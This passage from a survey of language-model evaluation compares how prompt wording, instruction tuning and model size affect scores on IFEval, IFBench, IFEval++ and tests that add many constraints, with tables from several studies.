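The same floor affects one of Hua and colleagues' results. Their human graders found that 88% of SimpleQA questions had the same result under every template, the highest figure of the six tests. But the model, GPT-4.1-mini, answered only 16% of SimpleQA questions correctly in the study by Faghih and colleagues, so most of the questions with stable results were probably answered wrong every time.

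On multiple-choice tests, the floor is the score one would get by guessing. A model that picks at random among four options on 1,000 questions, guessing afresh for each prompt, scores close to 25% every time, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Yet any two prompts give the same answer only a quarter of the time. A model that always chooses "A", an extreme case of the label bias described earlier, also scores 25% if the correct answers are evenly distributed, but its answers agree perfectly across prompts. Judged by accuracy alone, both models look robust, even though neither can answer the questions.

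### Comparing sizes fairly

A study of model size should compare models from one family at the same stage of training. It should run them all at the same numerical precision, with the same questions, prompts and examples, and with thinking mode either on or off for all of them. The scoring should accept a correct answer in any form, or report wrong answers and wrong formats separately.

A study of prompt sensitivity also needs to measure how much results vary when the same prompt is run again. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, uses prompts to extract items such as small flaws, which it then scores. *PRISM* tested paraphrases of these prompts and also ran the original prompts a second time. The flaws extracted with the paraphrased prompts overlapped with the original extraction by 0.75, compared with 0.68 for two runs of the original prompts. Without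 the second run, the 0.75 overlap might have been mistaken for prompt sensitivity.

A study that compares models of different sizes can't hold accuracy fixed. Comparing models only on questions that both can answer removes the questions that the small model always fails. But it also favors the large model, which often answers by a wide margin the questions that the small model barely gets right. If each model is tested on all the questions it can answer, the large model's set includes harder ones, on which its margins may be thin. Reporting both comparisons, along with the margins and shifts where probabilities are available, would show how much of a large model's steadiness comes from the questions being easier for it.

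## Does instruction tuning make a model less sensitive to the prompt?

Instruction tuning can make a model less sensitive to wording, but much of the benefit is limited to tasks and phrasings close to the training data. Giving small and large models the same extra training for one narrow task closed most of the gap between them, but the larger model kept nearly all of its lead on a broader test of knowledge. Comparisons of published base and chat models conflict, so controlled training experiments are better evidence.

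### Phrasings absent from the training data

Users rarely type an instruction exactly as it appeared in a model's training data. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, measured how much this matters. They asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write instructions for MMLU and for tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, and compared these with instructions from each model's training data for the same type of task. They scored the answers by probability ranking.

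The table shows average accuracy and its standard deviation across instructions, both in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, familiar phrasings | Accuracy, new phrasings | Drop | Deviation, familiar | Deviation, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | 57.3 | 54.2 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 61.4 | 59.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | 44.1 | 38.5 | 5.6 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Alpaca 13B | 49.1 | 43.9 | 5.2 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
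| T0++ 11B | 52.6 | 49.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

The last figure for Alpaca 13B is the average of its four task groups, because the paper's overall figure of 14.0 doesn't match them.

Sun and colleagues found that all five models did worse with new phrasings than with familiar ones, by 3.8 points on average, and the scores of four varied at least twice as much. Size made little difference. The larger Flan-T5 and Alpaca models lost slightly less accuracy than the smaller ones, but their scores varied just as much between new phrasings. In a separate test of Flan-T5 at sizes from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, the drop didn't clearly shrink as the model grew. They tested nothing larger than 13 billion parameters, so greater size could still help beyond that point.

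The drop was very uneven. On MMLU, four of the five models lost less than a point or gained slightly. On BIG-bench tasks with several categories to choose from, Alpaca 7B fell from 32.1% to 16.4%. Sun and colleagues suspect that the students' MMLU instructions happened to resemble the training data. In Flan-T5 11B, the representations of the new MMLU instructions were indeed closer to those of familiar instructions than the representations of the new BIG-bench instructions were. But across all instructions, this distance was only weakly linked to lost accuracy.

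One experiment suggests that Flan-T5 11B relies partly on recognizing familiar wording. On seven BIG-bench datasets, it did better on average with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one. The wrong instruction still called for the same kind of output, such as a category, which may have been enough for the model to do the task.

These results show that instruction-tuned models are sensitive to new wording. The study included no untuned models, so it doesn't show whether tuning made them more or less sensitive. For BIG-bench, the two sets of instructions also differed in more than familiarity, because the familiar ones were generic, while the students wrote theirs for a specific task.

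Sun and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with about 1,000 training examples and paraphrases from GPT-4. They left the model's parameters alone and trained only a prefix, a string of artificial tokens placed before every instruction. The training minimized two quantities together:

loss = error on the correct answer + 0.8 × difference between the predictions for the original and paraphrased instructions

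This raised Alpaca 7B's score on BIG-bench with new phrasings from 42.9% to 46.6%, and Flan-T5 3B's from 51.9% to 53.7%. Training all of Flan-T5 3B's parameters on the same paraphrases, without the second term, lowered its score to 42.3%. Adding paraphrases to a small training set can therefore make a model perform worse.

### One model before and after tuning

In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) measured the same models before and after training on one task. All were already instruction-tuned, so the experiment tests the effect of additional tuning, not the step from base model to chat model.

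The task was to judge whether a passage answers a search query. For each query, a program ranked 100 passages by how much more probable "Relevant" was than "Irrelevant" as the model's answer. The score, given here on a scale from 0 to 100, is higher when the most relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten. Choi tested every model with ten phrasings of the instruction, none of them identical to a training instruction.

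Choi trained each model on 10,000 pairs of queries and passages, using the same instruction for every pair. Instruction A asks only whether the passage answers the query. Instruction B adds a detailed definition of relevance and rules out passages that only share the query's topic. Choi used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, and leaves the model's original parameters fixed. Choi repeated each training run with three random seeds, and the table gives the averages.

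| Model | Score before | Deviation before | Score after A | Deviation after A | Score after B | Deviation after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.5 | 9.1 | 52.4 | 2.7 | 50.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.8 | 3.3 | 72.4 | 1.4 | 71.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.0 | 1.3 | 74.1 | 0.9 | 72.9 | 1.9 |

Before tuning, the smallest model scored between 20 and 48 depending on the phrasing, and its deviation was seven times the largest model's. After tuning with instruction A, it scored between 48 and 55. Scores near 50 are far from the top of the scale, so a ceiling effect can't explain the narrower range.

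Tuning reduced the deviation by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models, and these reductions were statistically reliable with both instructions. In the 8B model, neither instruction produced a reliable change, but the deviation was reliably higher after tuning with instruction B than with instruction A. The difference was 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 1.7, and it had the same direction in all three runs. A third training instruction, whose definition was intermediate in detail, gave almost the same result as B. Three instructions are too few to tell whether length, detail or something else causes the difference.

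Tuning with B still raised the 8B model's average score. Its scores spread out because they rose for eight phrasings and fell slightly for two. One of those two was the question "Does the passage answer the query?", followed only by the two allowed labels.

Two other models of similar size responded differently from each other, so size doesn't determine how much a model gains from tuning. Gemma-2-9B had a deviation of 0.86 before tuning, 0.59 after A and 0.83 after B. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, but Gemma's difference between A and B could be due to chance. Mistral-7B started at 1.74, about twice Gemma's deviation, and changed little, falling to 1.65 after A and 1.55 after B.

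### The scoring check

Choi also tested whether the method of reading the answer could change the conclusion. Qwen3-8B judged whether a product matched a shopping query, again with ten phrasings. The answer was either what the model wrote or whichever label a program found more probable. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy in percentage points.

| Method | Before tuning | Tuned with phrasing 1 | Tuned with phrasing 10 |
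|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| More probable label | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The model became more sensitive to the prompt after tuning when sensitivity was measured from its written answers, but it became slightly less sensitive or stayed the same when sensitivity was measured from the label probabilities. Average accuracy was nearly identical with both methods. The model wrote a valid label 99.8% of the time, so formatting errors can't explain the disagreement.

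These differences are half a point or less, and Choi gives no confidence intervals for them. They are a reason to distrust small changes in sensitivity measured with any single scoring method, but they don't cast doubt on the much larger reductions in the 1.7B and 4B models.

The ten phrasings in this test included the training instructions, unlike those in the passage test. After tuning with phrasing 1, accuracy on written answers rose by 5.5 points with that phrasing and by 0.3 to 2.3 points with the other nine. Some of the extra deviation therefore comes from a larger gain on the trained wording, similar to the advantage of familiar instructions in the study by Sun and colleagues. Tuning with phrasing 10 did not clearly show this pattern.

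### Training on many phrasings

If models do best with familiar wording, training them on more wordings might make them less sensitive to the prompt. Sadrieh tested this on four base models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B. The training data came from 48 datasets, including question answering, summarization and sentiment classification, with several human-written phrasings for most of them. The eleven test datasets covered other kinds of task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

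The main measure is the variance of an item's score across phrasings, again counting only items the model can solve. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the model's text overlaps with the correct answer. If every score were either 0 or 1, failing with one phrasing in seven would give a variance of 0.12, and failing with one in fifteen would give 0.06.

The next table compares models trained on one phrasing per dataset with models trained on several. "Familiar tasks" are new questions from the training datasets, in phrasings that the second group saw during training.

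| Model | Familiar tasks, one phrasing | Familiar tasks, several | New tasks, one phrasing | New tasks, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.066 | 0.027 | 0.149 | 0.114 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.070 | 0.033 | 0.133 | 0.124 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.026 | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.031 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

On familiar tasks, tuning on several phrasings cut the variance by more than half in three of the four models. On new tasks, it cut the variance by at most 23%, and Qwen3-8B didn't improve. Most of the benefit therefore came from covering the wordings used in the test, not from a general ability to ignore wording.

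Even the 23% for Llama 3.2 1B depends on which single phrasing is used for comparison. When Sadrieh trained the model on a different phrasing, its variance on new tasks was 0.103, lower than when it was trained on several phrasings. No single phrasing was consistently best across models, so there was no easy way to pick a good one in advance.

Training on several phrasings did reliably raise the average score on new tasks, by 1.4 to 4.1 points over the single phrasing in the table. This also took more training steps because each question appeared several times, but early tests showed no benefit from longer training alone.

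### When phrasings pull in opposite directions

Sadrieh found a reason in the gradients why training on several phrasings didn't help more. A training example's gradient gives the direction and relative size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the error. Each phrasing of a question has its own gradient, and ordinary training averages them.

For 57% of the parameters in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two phrasings produced gradients with opposite signs. Averaging the gradients across phrasings reduced their size by about a fifth. The figures were similar for the 8B Llama. Conflict was greatest in the first layers and declined in later ones, perhaps because later layers depend less on the exact wording.

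Sadrieh adapted a technique for merging separately trained models to combine these gradients. Suppose four phrasings call for changes of +5, +3, −2 and +0.1 to one parameter. The plain average is about +1.5. The new method, PROMPT-TIES, works in three steps:

1. Set the smallest 20% of the changes in each phrasing's gradient to zero. Here, this removes the +0.1.
2. Add up the positive and negative changes separately and keep the direction with the larger total. The positive changes total 8 and the negative ones 2, so the direction is positive.
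3. Average only the changes in that direction. The result is +4.

A variant, PROMPT-DARE, removes a random 20% of the changes in the first step and enlarges the rest to compensate. The table shows the variance on new tasks. Both the plain average and the merging methods put all phrasings of a question in the same training batch.

| Model | Plain average | PROMPT-TIES | PROMPT-DARE | Lowest of all ten training runs |
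|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.119 | 0.067 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0.029 |

Merging roughly halved the variance in the two small models and reduced their accuracy only slightly. It didn't consistently improve performance with their worst phrasing, because the gains and losses on individual items largely canceled out.

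A model can become more consistent across phrasings and still be wrong, as results on COPA show. COPA asks which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect of an event. Sadrieh picked the six items on which the 1B Llama varied most after ordinary training on shuffled phrasings. With seven phrasings each, that model got 20 of 42 answers right, and the PROMPT-TIES version got 29. The PROMPT-TIES version gave the same answer under all seven phrasings for four of the items, but for one of these it was always wrong, choosing that a couple who had just got engaged then "took some time apart". Because Sadrieh selected items on which the first model was unstable, almost any second model would look more consistent on them.

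Two older methods that add a second training goal did less well. In *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to represent paraphrases of an instruction similarly and different instructions differently. They reported an average accuracy gain of 2.5% on altered instructions. In Sadrieh's comparison, the method left the small models with variances of 0.119 and 0.130, about the same as ordinary training on several phrasings. The other method, which penalizes differences between the model's predictions for paraphrases, gave the lowest variance for Llama 3.1 8B but the highest for both Qwen models.

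Sadrieh found that Yan and colleagues' method made the model's internal representations of paraphrases more similar at the end of the correct answer, but not at the end of the prompt, where the model begins to answer. Moving the training goal to the end of the prompt made them more similar there, but the variance didn't fall, and Qwen3-0.6B's average score dropped by 4.4 points. Similar representations are therefore not enough to make the answers steadier.

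### How much of the gap is size?

In Sadrieh's study, the best models with about 1 billion parameters still had a variance of about 0.06, while the best 8B models were below 0.03. If these figures are taken at face value, no training method let a 1B model catch up with an 8B one. All four models are small by the definition used here.

However, Sadrieh trained the two sizes differently, updating all the parameters of the two smaller models but using LoRA adapters for the 8B models to save computation. This may also explain why merging gradients helped only the smaller models, since updates to adapters are harder to combine parameter by parameter. Qwen3-8B's output layer also stayed fixed, unlike the 8B Llama's.

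The effect of model size also depends on the measure. Larger Qwen models varied less on single items, but the gap between their best and worst phrasings on a whole dataset, averaged over all training runs, widened from 22.5 points at 0.6B to 29.6 at 8B. For Llama, that gap narrowed from 28.7 points at 1B to 21.7 at 8B.

When a program ranked the possible answers by probability instead of scoring the model's text, most of the difference in variance disappeared. Average variance over all training runs was 0.163 for the smaller Llama and 0.148 for the larger, and 0.064 and 0.058 for the two Qwen models. Merging gradients also made little difference under this scoring. Sadrieh argues that ranking is too easy for capable models to reveal their sensitivity. But Qwen3-8B's average accuracy was only about 50%, far below the maximum. Seleznyov and colleagues' formatting tests showed the reverse pattern,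 so neither way of scoring consistently favors larger models.

### The same question in four formats

A study of GLM4 models offers a cleaner comparison of size and training. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended questions. Each format had three paraphrases, and a model solved a format if it answered at least two of them correctly. The measure of robustness is a ratio:

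robustness = (questions solved in all four formats) / (questions solved in at least one format)

This measures consistency across answer formats, a harder test than rewording, and higher values are better. Liu and colleagues trained all the models' parameters on about 9,500 questions in all four formats, then tested the models on different questions from the same sources.

| Model | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four | Robustness |
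|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 76.7% | 12.1% | 0.158 |
| GLM4-9B, trained on four formats | 92.2% | 19.6% | 0.213 |
| GLM4-32B | 89.9% | 26.0% | 0.289 |
| GLM4-32B, trained on four formats | 93.3% | 31.1% | 0.333 |

The extra training helped both models, but the 9B model with it was still less robust than the 32B model without it. The gap between the two sizes shrank only from 0.132 to 0.121 when both had the training. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.100 to 0.149 with the training, but a 70B model without it scored 0.207.

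Robustness depended more on the variety of formats than on the amount of training. Training GLM4-9B on extra multiple-choice questions alone raised its multiple-choice score from 47.7% to 53.2% but slightly lowered its robustness, to 0.148. Converting just 30% of the training questions into all four formats, with the same total number of training examples, raised robustness to between 0.188 and 0.197. Little of the benefit carried over to BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of difficult tasks, where training on all four formats raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.2 points.

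The ratio includes some questions that a model "solved in at least one format" only by guessing, since a random guess has a 50% chance of being right on the true-or-false version. These questions lower the measured robustness of both models, but probably more for the smaller one, which can answer fewer questions without guessing.

### Why training closes one gap and not the other

In Choi's passage test, the difference in deviation between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B was 7.8 points before tuning. It fell to 1.8 points after both models were tuned with instruction A, and to 1.1 points with instruction B. After tuning with B, the 4B model deviated slightly less than the 8B model. In the GLM4 study, by contrast, more than 90% of the gap between model sizes remained after tuning.

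The most likely reason is that answering exam questions requires more outside knowledge than judging passages. To judge a passage, a model needs to understand the instruction, but the information it needs is mostly in the prompt. A small model can learn from a few thousand examples to do this task however the instruction is worded. Answering an exam question without options also requires knowledge that isn't in the prompt. Training can teach a model to handle a new format, but it adds much less of the missing knowledge. GLM4-9B solved 27% of the open-ended questions before training and 34% after, which limits how many it could solve in all four formats.

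For a single, well-defined task, tuning can therefore make up for much of the difference in model size. After tuning, Qwen3-4B had a deviation of about 1.5 points, close to the untuned 8B model's 1.3, and an equal or slightly higher average score. The 1.7B model improved far more, but its deviation was still twice that of the untuned 8B model. For general use, where the tasks aren't known in advance, the evidence favors a larger model with varied training over a smaller one with the same training, though only the GLM4 study compares the two under equal conditions.

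## Do small models still trail large ones on IFEval and its successors?

The best small models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, have nearly caught up with large ones on IFEval. They still trail on two newer tests: IFBench, which uses unfamiliar constraints, and IFEval++, which checks whether a model passes every variant of a request. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer usually trail on IFEval too.

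### IFEval scores in one model family

Alibaba's Qwen team released the Qwen3.5 models in early 2026, including five dense models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The team published IFEval scores for the two smallest with thinking mode on and off, but only one score each for the 4B, 9B and 27B models. Thinking is on by default for these larger models, so we assume in the table that it was on.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
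|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 52.1% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 61.2% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | – | 89.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | – | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | – | 95.0% |

With thinking on, the IFEval score doubles from 0.8 to 4 billion parameters, then rises by only five points from 4 to 27 billion. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score near 90% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The difference between the 4B and 9B models could therefore be due to chance, but the 27B model's lead over the 4B model is probably real.

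Thinking raised the 2B model's score by 17 points but lowered the 0.8B model's by 8, which widened the gap between them from 9 points to 35. Qwen warns that the 0.8B model is more prone than the others to thinking loops, in which it keeps reasoning and may never finish its response. Loops may explain part of the loss, but thinking raised the 0.8B model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 29.7% to 42.3%.

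Turning thinking on or off can also change which generation scores higher. The older Qwen3-1.7B scores 68.2% with thinking off, seven points above Qwen3.5-2B, but 72.5% with thinking on, six points below it.

### Models of the same size

IFEval scores vary widely among models of similar size. Liquid AI reports 52.4% for Llama 3.2 1B and 86.2% for its own LFM2.5 1.2B. That 34-point gap is far larger than the gap between the 4B and 27B Qwen3.5 models.

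The differences are smaller at around 8 billion parameters. Dong and colleagues measured 73.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.6% for Qwen3-8B, and Qwen reports 91.5% for Qwen3.5-9B. Some of this progress comes from thinking mode, which Qwen2.5-7B doesn't have. Llama 3.3 70B scored 92.1% without thinking in Dong and colleagues' study, so the newest of these small models nearly matches it.

Some much larger models score no higher than Qwen3.5-4B. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model from the previous generation with 235 billion total parameters, scores 87.8%. LG's K-EXAONE, which has 236 billion parameters, scores 89.7% in its reasoning mode, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects published results.

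### IFBench and its unfamiliar constraints

High scores on IFEval could mean that models have learned to follow constraints in general, or only the 25 types the test uses. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test which is true. It has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, all of which a short program can check. One requires two statements for every question in the response, another requires every Nth word to be in French, and a third requires every standard punctuation mark, including the interrobang (?!).

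Pyatkin and colleagues collected some of the constraints from people who use language models and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They added these constraints to real user requests that had been left out of the public release of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. People checked that each constraint suited its request. IFBench is scored like IFEval, with a strict and a loose version. *LIFT* (2026), another benchmark paper, notes that IFBench has at most two constraints per prompt, compared with three in IFEval. IFBench's lower scores therefore don't come from longer lists of constraints.

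When IFBench appeared in July 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it. An 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 81.1% on IFEval and 25.5% on IFBench. It met 7% of IFBench's constraints on word choice.

### Evidence of overfitting

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning they have learned its particular constraints better than the general skill. The drop in scores alone doesn't prove this, because the researchers also chose constraints that would be challenging. Writing every fifth word in French would probably be harder than avoiding commas even for a model that had never trained on either.

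The stronger evidence comes from Nvidia's report on its Nemotron-4 340B model, which Pyatkin and colleagues cite. The report describes making training data by combining instructions with IFEval's types of constraint. A model trained this way can get a high score without having seen any of the test prompts, because its training data applied the same 25 types of constraint to other requests.

Pyatkin and colleagues also trained the Tülu model on constraints with different numeric ranges. In one condition, the training and test ranges did not overlap. For example, the model was trained with limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested with limits of 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's range or a wider one, so training on a type of constraint carried over imperfectly to new numbers.

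In another experiment, they started with 29 training constraints that appear in neither test and added 5 to 25 from IFEval. The model did best on IFEval when training included all 25, but its IFBench score depended less on how many they added, as one would expect if some of the gain on IFEval is specific to that test.

But some skills seem to transfer from training on other constraints. When Pyatkin and colleagues left all the capitalization constraints or all the layout constraints out of training, the model's IFEval score barely changed. Leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered the score more, which suggests that those skills need direct practice.

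### IFBench scores by size

The next table gives IFBench scores for the five Qwen3.5 models, again with thinking on, and for four larger systems. It also includes scores on MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model keeps following instructions and remembers details over a conversation. The larger systems' scores come from Alibaba Cloud's announcement of Qwen3.5 and Qwen's card for the 397B model.

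| Model | IFBench | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 21.0% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 41.3% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 59.2% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.5% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 76.5% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.4% | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.0% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.4% | 64.2% |

The 27B model leads the 4B model by 17 points on IFBench, compared with 5 on IFEval. Much of this difference arises because both models score close to the maximum on IFEval. The 4B model fails about twice as often as the 27B model on IFEval (10.2% against 5.0%) and 1.7 times as often on IFBench (40.8% against 23.5%), so the larger model's relative advantage is about the same on both tests.

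Scores on IFEval and IFBench don't improve beyond 27 billion parameters. The mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion total parameters matches the 27B model on IFBench and scores lower on IFEval, at 92.6%. It leads by seven points on MultiChallenge, so a larger model may still help in conversations, though not with single requests.

Qwen3.5-9B matches or slightly beats Claude Opus 4.5 on all three tests, including IFEval, where Claude scores 90.9%. But it trails Claude by 58.2% to 70.6% on SuperGPQA, a test of specialist knowledge in many fields. Following checkable constraints is a fairly narrow skill, and a small model can be good at it while scoring much lower on tests of knowledge.

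Models with similar IFEval scores can also have very different IFBench scores, whether they are large or small. GPT-OSS-120B, an open mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, scores slightly below Qwen3.5-4B on IFEval (88.9%) but ten points above it on IFBench (69.0%). Qwen3-235B-A22B scores 87.8% on IFEval and 51.7% on IFBench. If the drop from IFEval to IFBench reflects overfitting, large models can overfit too.

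Developers' own scores also depend on how they ran the tests. Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 2B (Reasoning)* republishes an IFBench score of 31.5% from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ten points below the score on Qwen's model card. Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 2B (Non-reasoning)* gives a score of 29.1% with thinking off. In Artificial Analysis's tests, thinking therefore added only 2.4 points on IFBench, which uses unfamiliar constraints, whereas in Qwen's tests it added 17 points on IFEval.

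IFBench's constraints may also become more familiar to models over time. Pyatkin and colleagues released the 29 training constraints and their checking programs along with the test, so developers can now train models on similar constraints. Such training could partly explain Qwen3.5-4B's lead over the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

### IFEval++ and ten versions of each request

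IFEval++, the set of prompt families described earlier, keeps IFEval's constraint types but requires a model to pass all ten prompts in a family. Each family has the original prompt, three rewordings, three versions with an extra, unscored requirement, and three with a changed target or task. Dong and colleagues used strict checking.

A language model wrote the new prompts, and GPT-5-mini screened them for contradictions and for mismatches with the checking programs. To test the screening, Dong and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini 3,000 prompts with deliberate errors, and it caught all but three. They then ran 46 models at temperature 0, with thinking turned on for models that support it.

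Every model passed a smaller share of the families than of the original prompts. GPT-5 fell from 95.9% to 78.4%, and Qwen3-0.6B, the weakest open model, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

Scores inevitably drop when a model has to succeed ten times instead of once, so Dong and colleagues also gave four models the original prompt ten times at temperature 1 and counted how often all ten responses passed.

| Model | Original prompt, once | Original prompt, all ten runs | All ten versions |
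|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

Qwen3-4B trails Llama 3.3 70B by 7 points on a single attempt and by 19 points when a model must succeed on all ten versions of a prompt. The gap is also 19 points when the same prompt is repeated ten times. Both models score about 15 points lower on ten different versions than on ten identical prompts. This comparison is imperfect because only the repeated runs used random sampling, but it suggests that the smaller model's main problem is general inconsistency rather than a particular sensitivity to changes in the prompt.

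The trend with model size is clearer when the prompts are only reworded. The next table shows how often each model passed the original prompt, and how often it passed both the original and all three rewordings.

| Model | Original prompt | Original and three rewordings | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 79.5% | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 3.2 |
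| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 5.5 |

Within the Qwen3 family, the smallest model loses twice as many points as the 8B model. It also fails more of the original prompts, so there are probably more requests that it can only just handle, where any change may make it miss a constraint. Llama 3.3 70B belongs to another family and doesn't use thinking, so its smaller drop isn't purely an effect of size.

Dong and colleagues find that larger models generally do better, with some exceptions. Qwen3-14B passed more families than Qwen3-32B, although it scored lower on the original prompts. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th of 26 open models on IFEval but 7th on IFEval++. Training made a large difference at the same size. Llama 3.3 70B passed 71.0% of the families, while its predecessor, Llama 3.1 70B, passed 57.1%.

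Large models also followed some constraints unreliably. Dong and colleagues took 48 IFEval prompts with word limits and varied the limit from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. With Qwen3-8B, a change from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many responses fail, and Qwen3-32B was also unstable. Requests for "around" a certain number of words were the hardest. On IFEval++, Qwen3-32B passed every version of only 40% of the prompts with a word limit, while GPT-5 did so for 88%.

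### What a score of 90% means at 4 billion parameters

Qwen3.5-4B's IFEval score of 89.8% is good evidence that it can handle a short list of common requirements, such as a title, a required keyword or a ban on commas. The model card doesn't specify which of IFEval's four scores this is. If it is the strict all-constraints rate, which Dong and colleagues say is the usual choice in recent model reports, the model misses at least one requirement in about one in ten requests.

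The same score is weak evidence of how well the model follows requirements that IFEval doesn't contain, since the model fails two in five requests on IFBench. It is also weak evidence of how often the model would succeed if users phrased the same request in their own ways. Qwen3.5-4B has no published IFEval++ score, but the older Qwen3-4B, whose IFEval score is only about five points lower, failed at least one version in nearly half of the families.

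Small differences between high scores don't mean much, partly because some of IFEval's prompts are faulty. Dong and colleagues found one that asks the model to repeat a sentence containing commas but also forbids commas. Another asks for a letter to appear at least six times, but the checker requires fewer than six. They corrected these errors before running their tests, but the errors still affect scores from the original version.

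When a program can check the requirements, a small model can make up for its inconsistency by making several attempts. Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write several responses to each prompt and counted the prompt as passed if any response met the constraints. With three responses per prompt, it passed more prompt families than Llama 3.3 70B did with one. The gains leveled off at about twelve responses.

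## Why does success collapse as constraints are added?

A response succeeds only if it meets every constraint, so the chances of meeting each one multiply together. A model that seldom misses any one constraint can fail a large share of requests that contain ten. Models also meet each constraint less often when the prompt contains others, so success falls even faster.

### The product rule

Suppose a model meets each of k constraints with probability p, and meeting one makes it neither more nor less likely to meet the others. Then:

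P(all constraints met) = p × p × … × p = pᵏ

With two constraints and p = 80%, the model meets the first in 80 of 100 responses and the second in 80% of those, so 64 responses meet both.

| Constraints | p = 95% | p = 80% | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 15 |
| 3 | 86% | 51% | 35 |
| 6 | 74% | 26% | 47 |
| 10 | 60% | 11% | 49 |

A 15-point gap between the two models' success rates on a single constraint becomes a 49-point gap at ten constraints. The gap is widest at about nine constraints and then narrows as both rates approach zero, but the ratio between them keeps growing. At ten constraints, the better model succeeds more than five times as often. To meet all ten in 90% of its responses, a model would need to meet each one 99% of the time.

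If constraints differ in difficulty, the rule multiplies their separate success rates. Two constraints at 50% and two at 90% give a joint success rate of about 20%, well below the 50% rate for each of the harder two.

### Early tests of the rule

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested the rule in a Japanese conference paper, *Estimating the Success Rate of Following Multiple Instructions from Individual Success Rates* (translated title). They predicted how often GPT-4o would meet all three constraints in held-out combinations. Multiplying the success rates for each constraint on its own predicted 65.2%, and multiplying the rates for each constraint within other sets of three predicted 60.9%. The actual rate was 61.9%.

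The same group ran a larger test in *When Instructions Multiply* (2025). Their benchmark, ManyIFEval, takes 216 tasks from IFEval and adds one to ten compatible constraints to each. Because each task stays the same as constraints are added, harder tasks can't explain the fall in success. Programs check every constraint, which matters because GPT-4o overrated its own responses. With ten constraints, it judged that 66% of them satisfied all ten, while the programs found that 21% did.

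The table applies the rule to five results with ten constraints. Its two predictions raise each model's average per-constraint rate to the tenth power. One uses the rate for constraints given alone, and the other uses the rate for constraints given in sets of ten.

| Model | Rate alone | Rate among ten | Predicted from rate alone | Predicted from rate among ten | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
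| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 75% | 60% | 6% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 97% | 94% | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 98% | 100% | 82% | 78% |

The first three models do almost equally well on single constraints, but their success with ten ranges from 2% to 48%, mainly because their per-constraint rates fall by different amounts. A small per-constraint gain can also produce a much larger gain on the whole request. In the two o3-mini rows, more reasoning raises the per-constraint rate by 4 points and whole-request success by 25 points.

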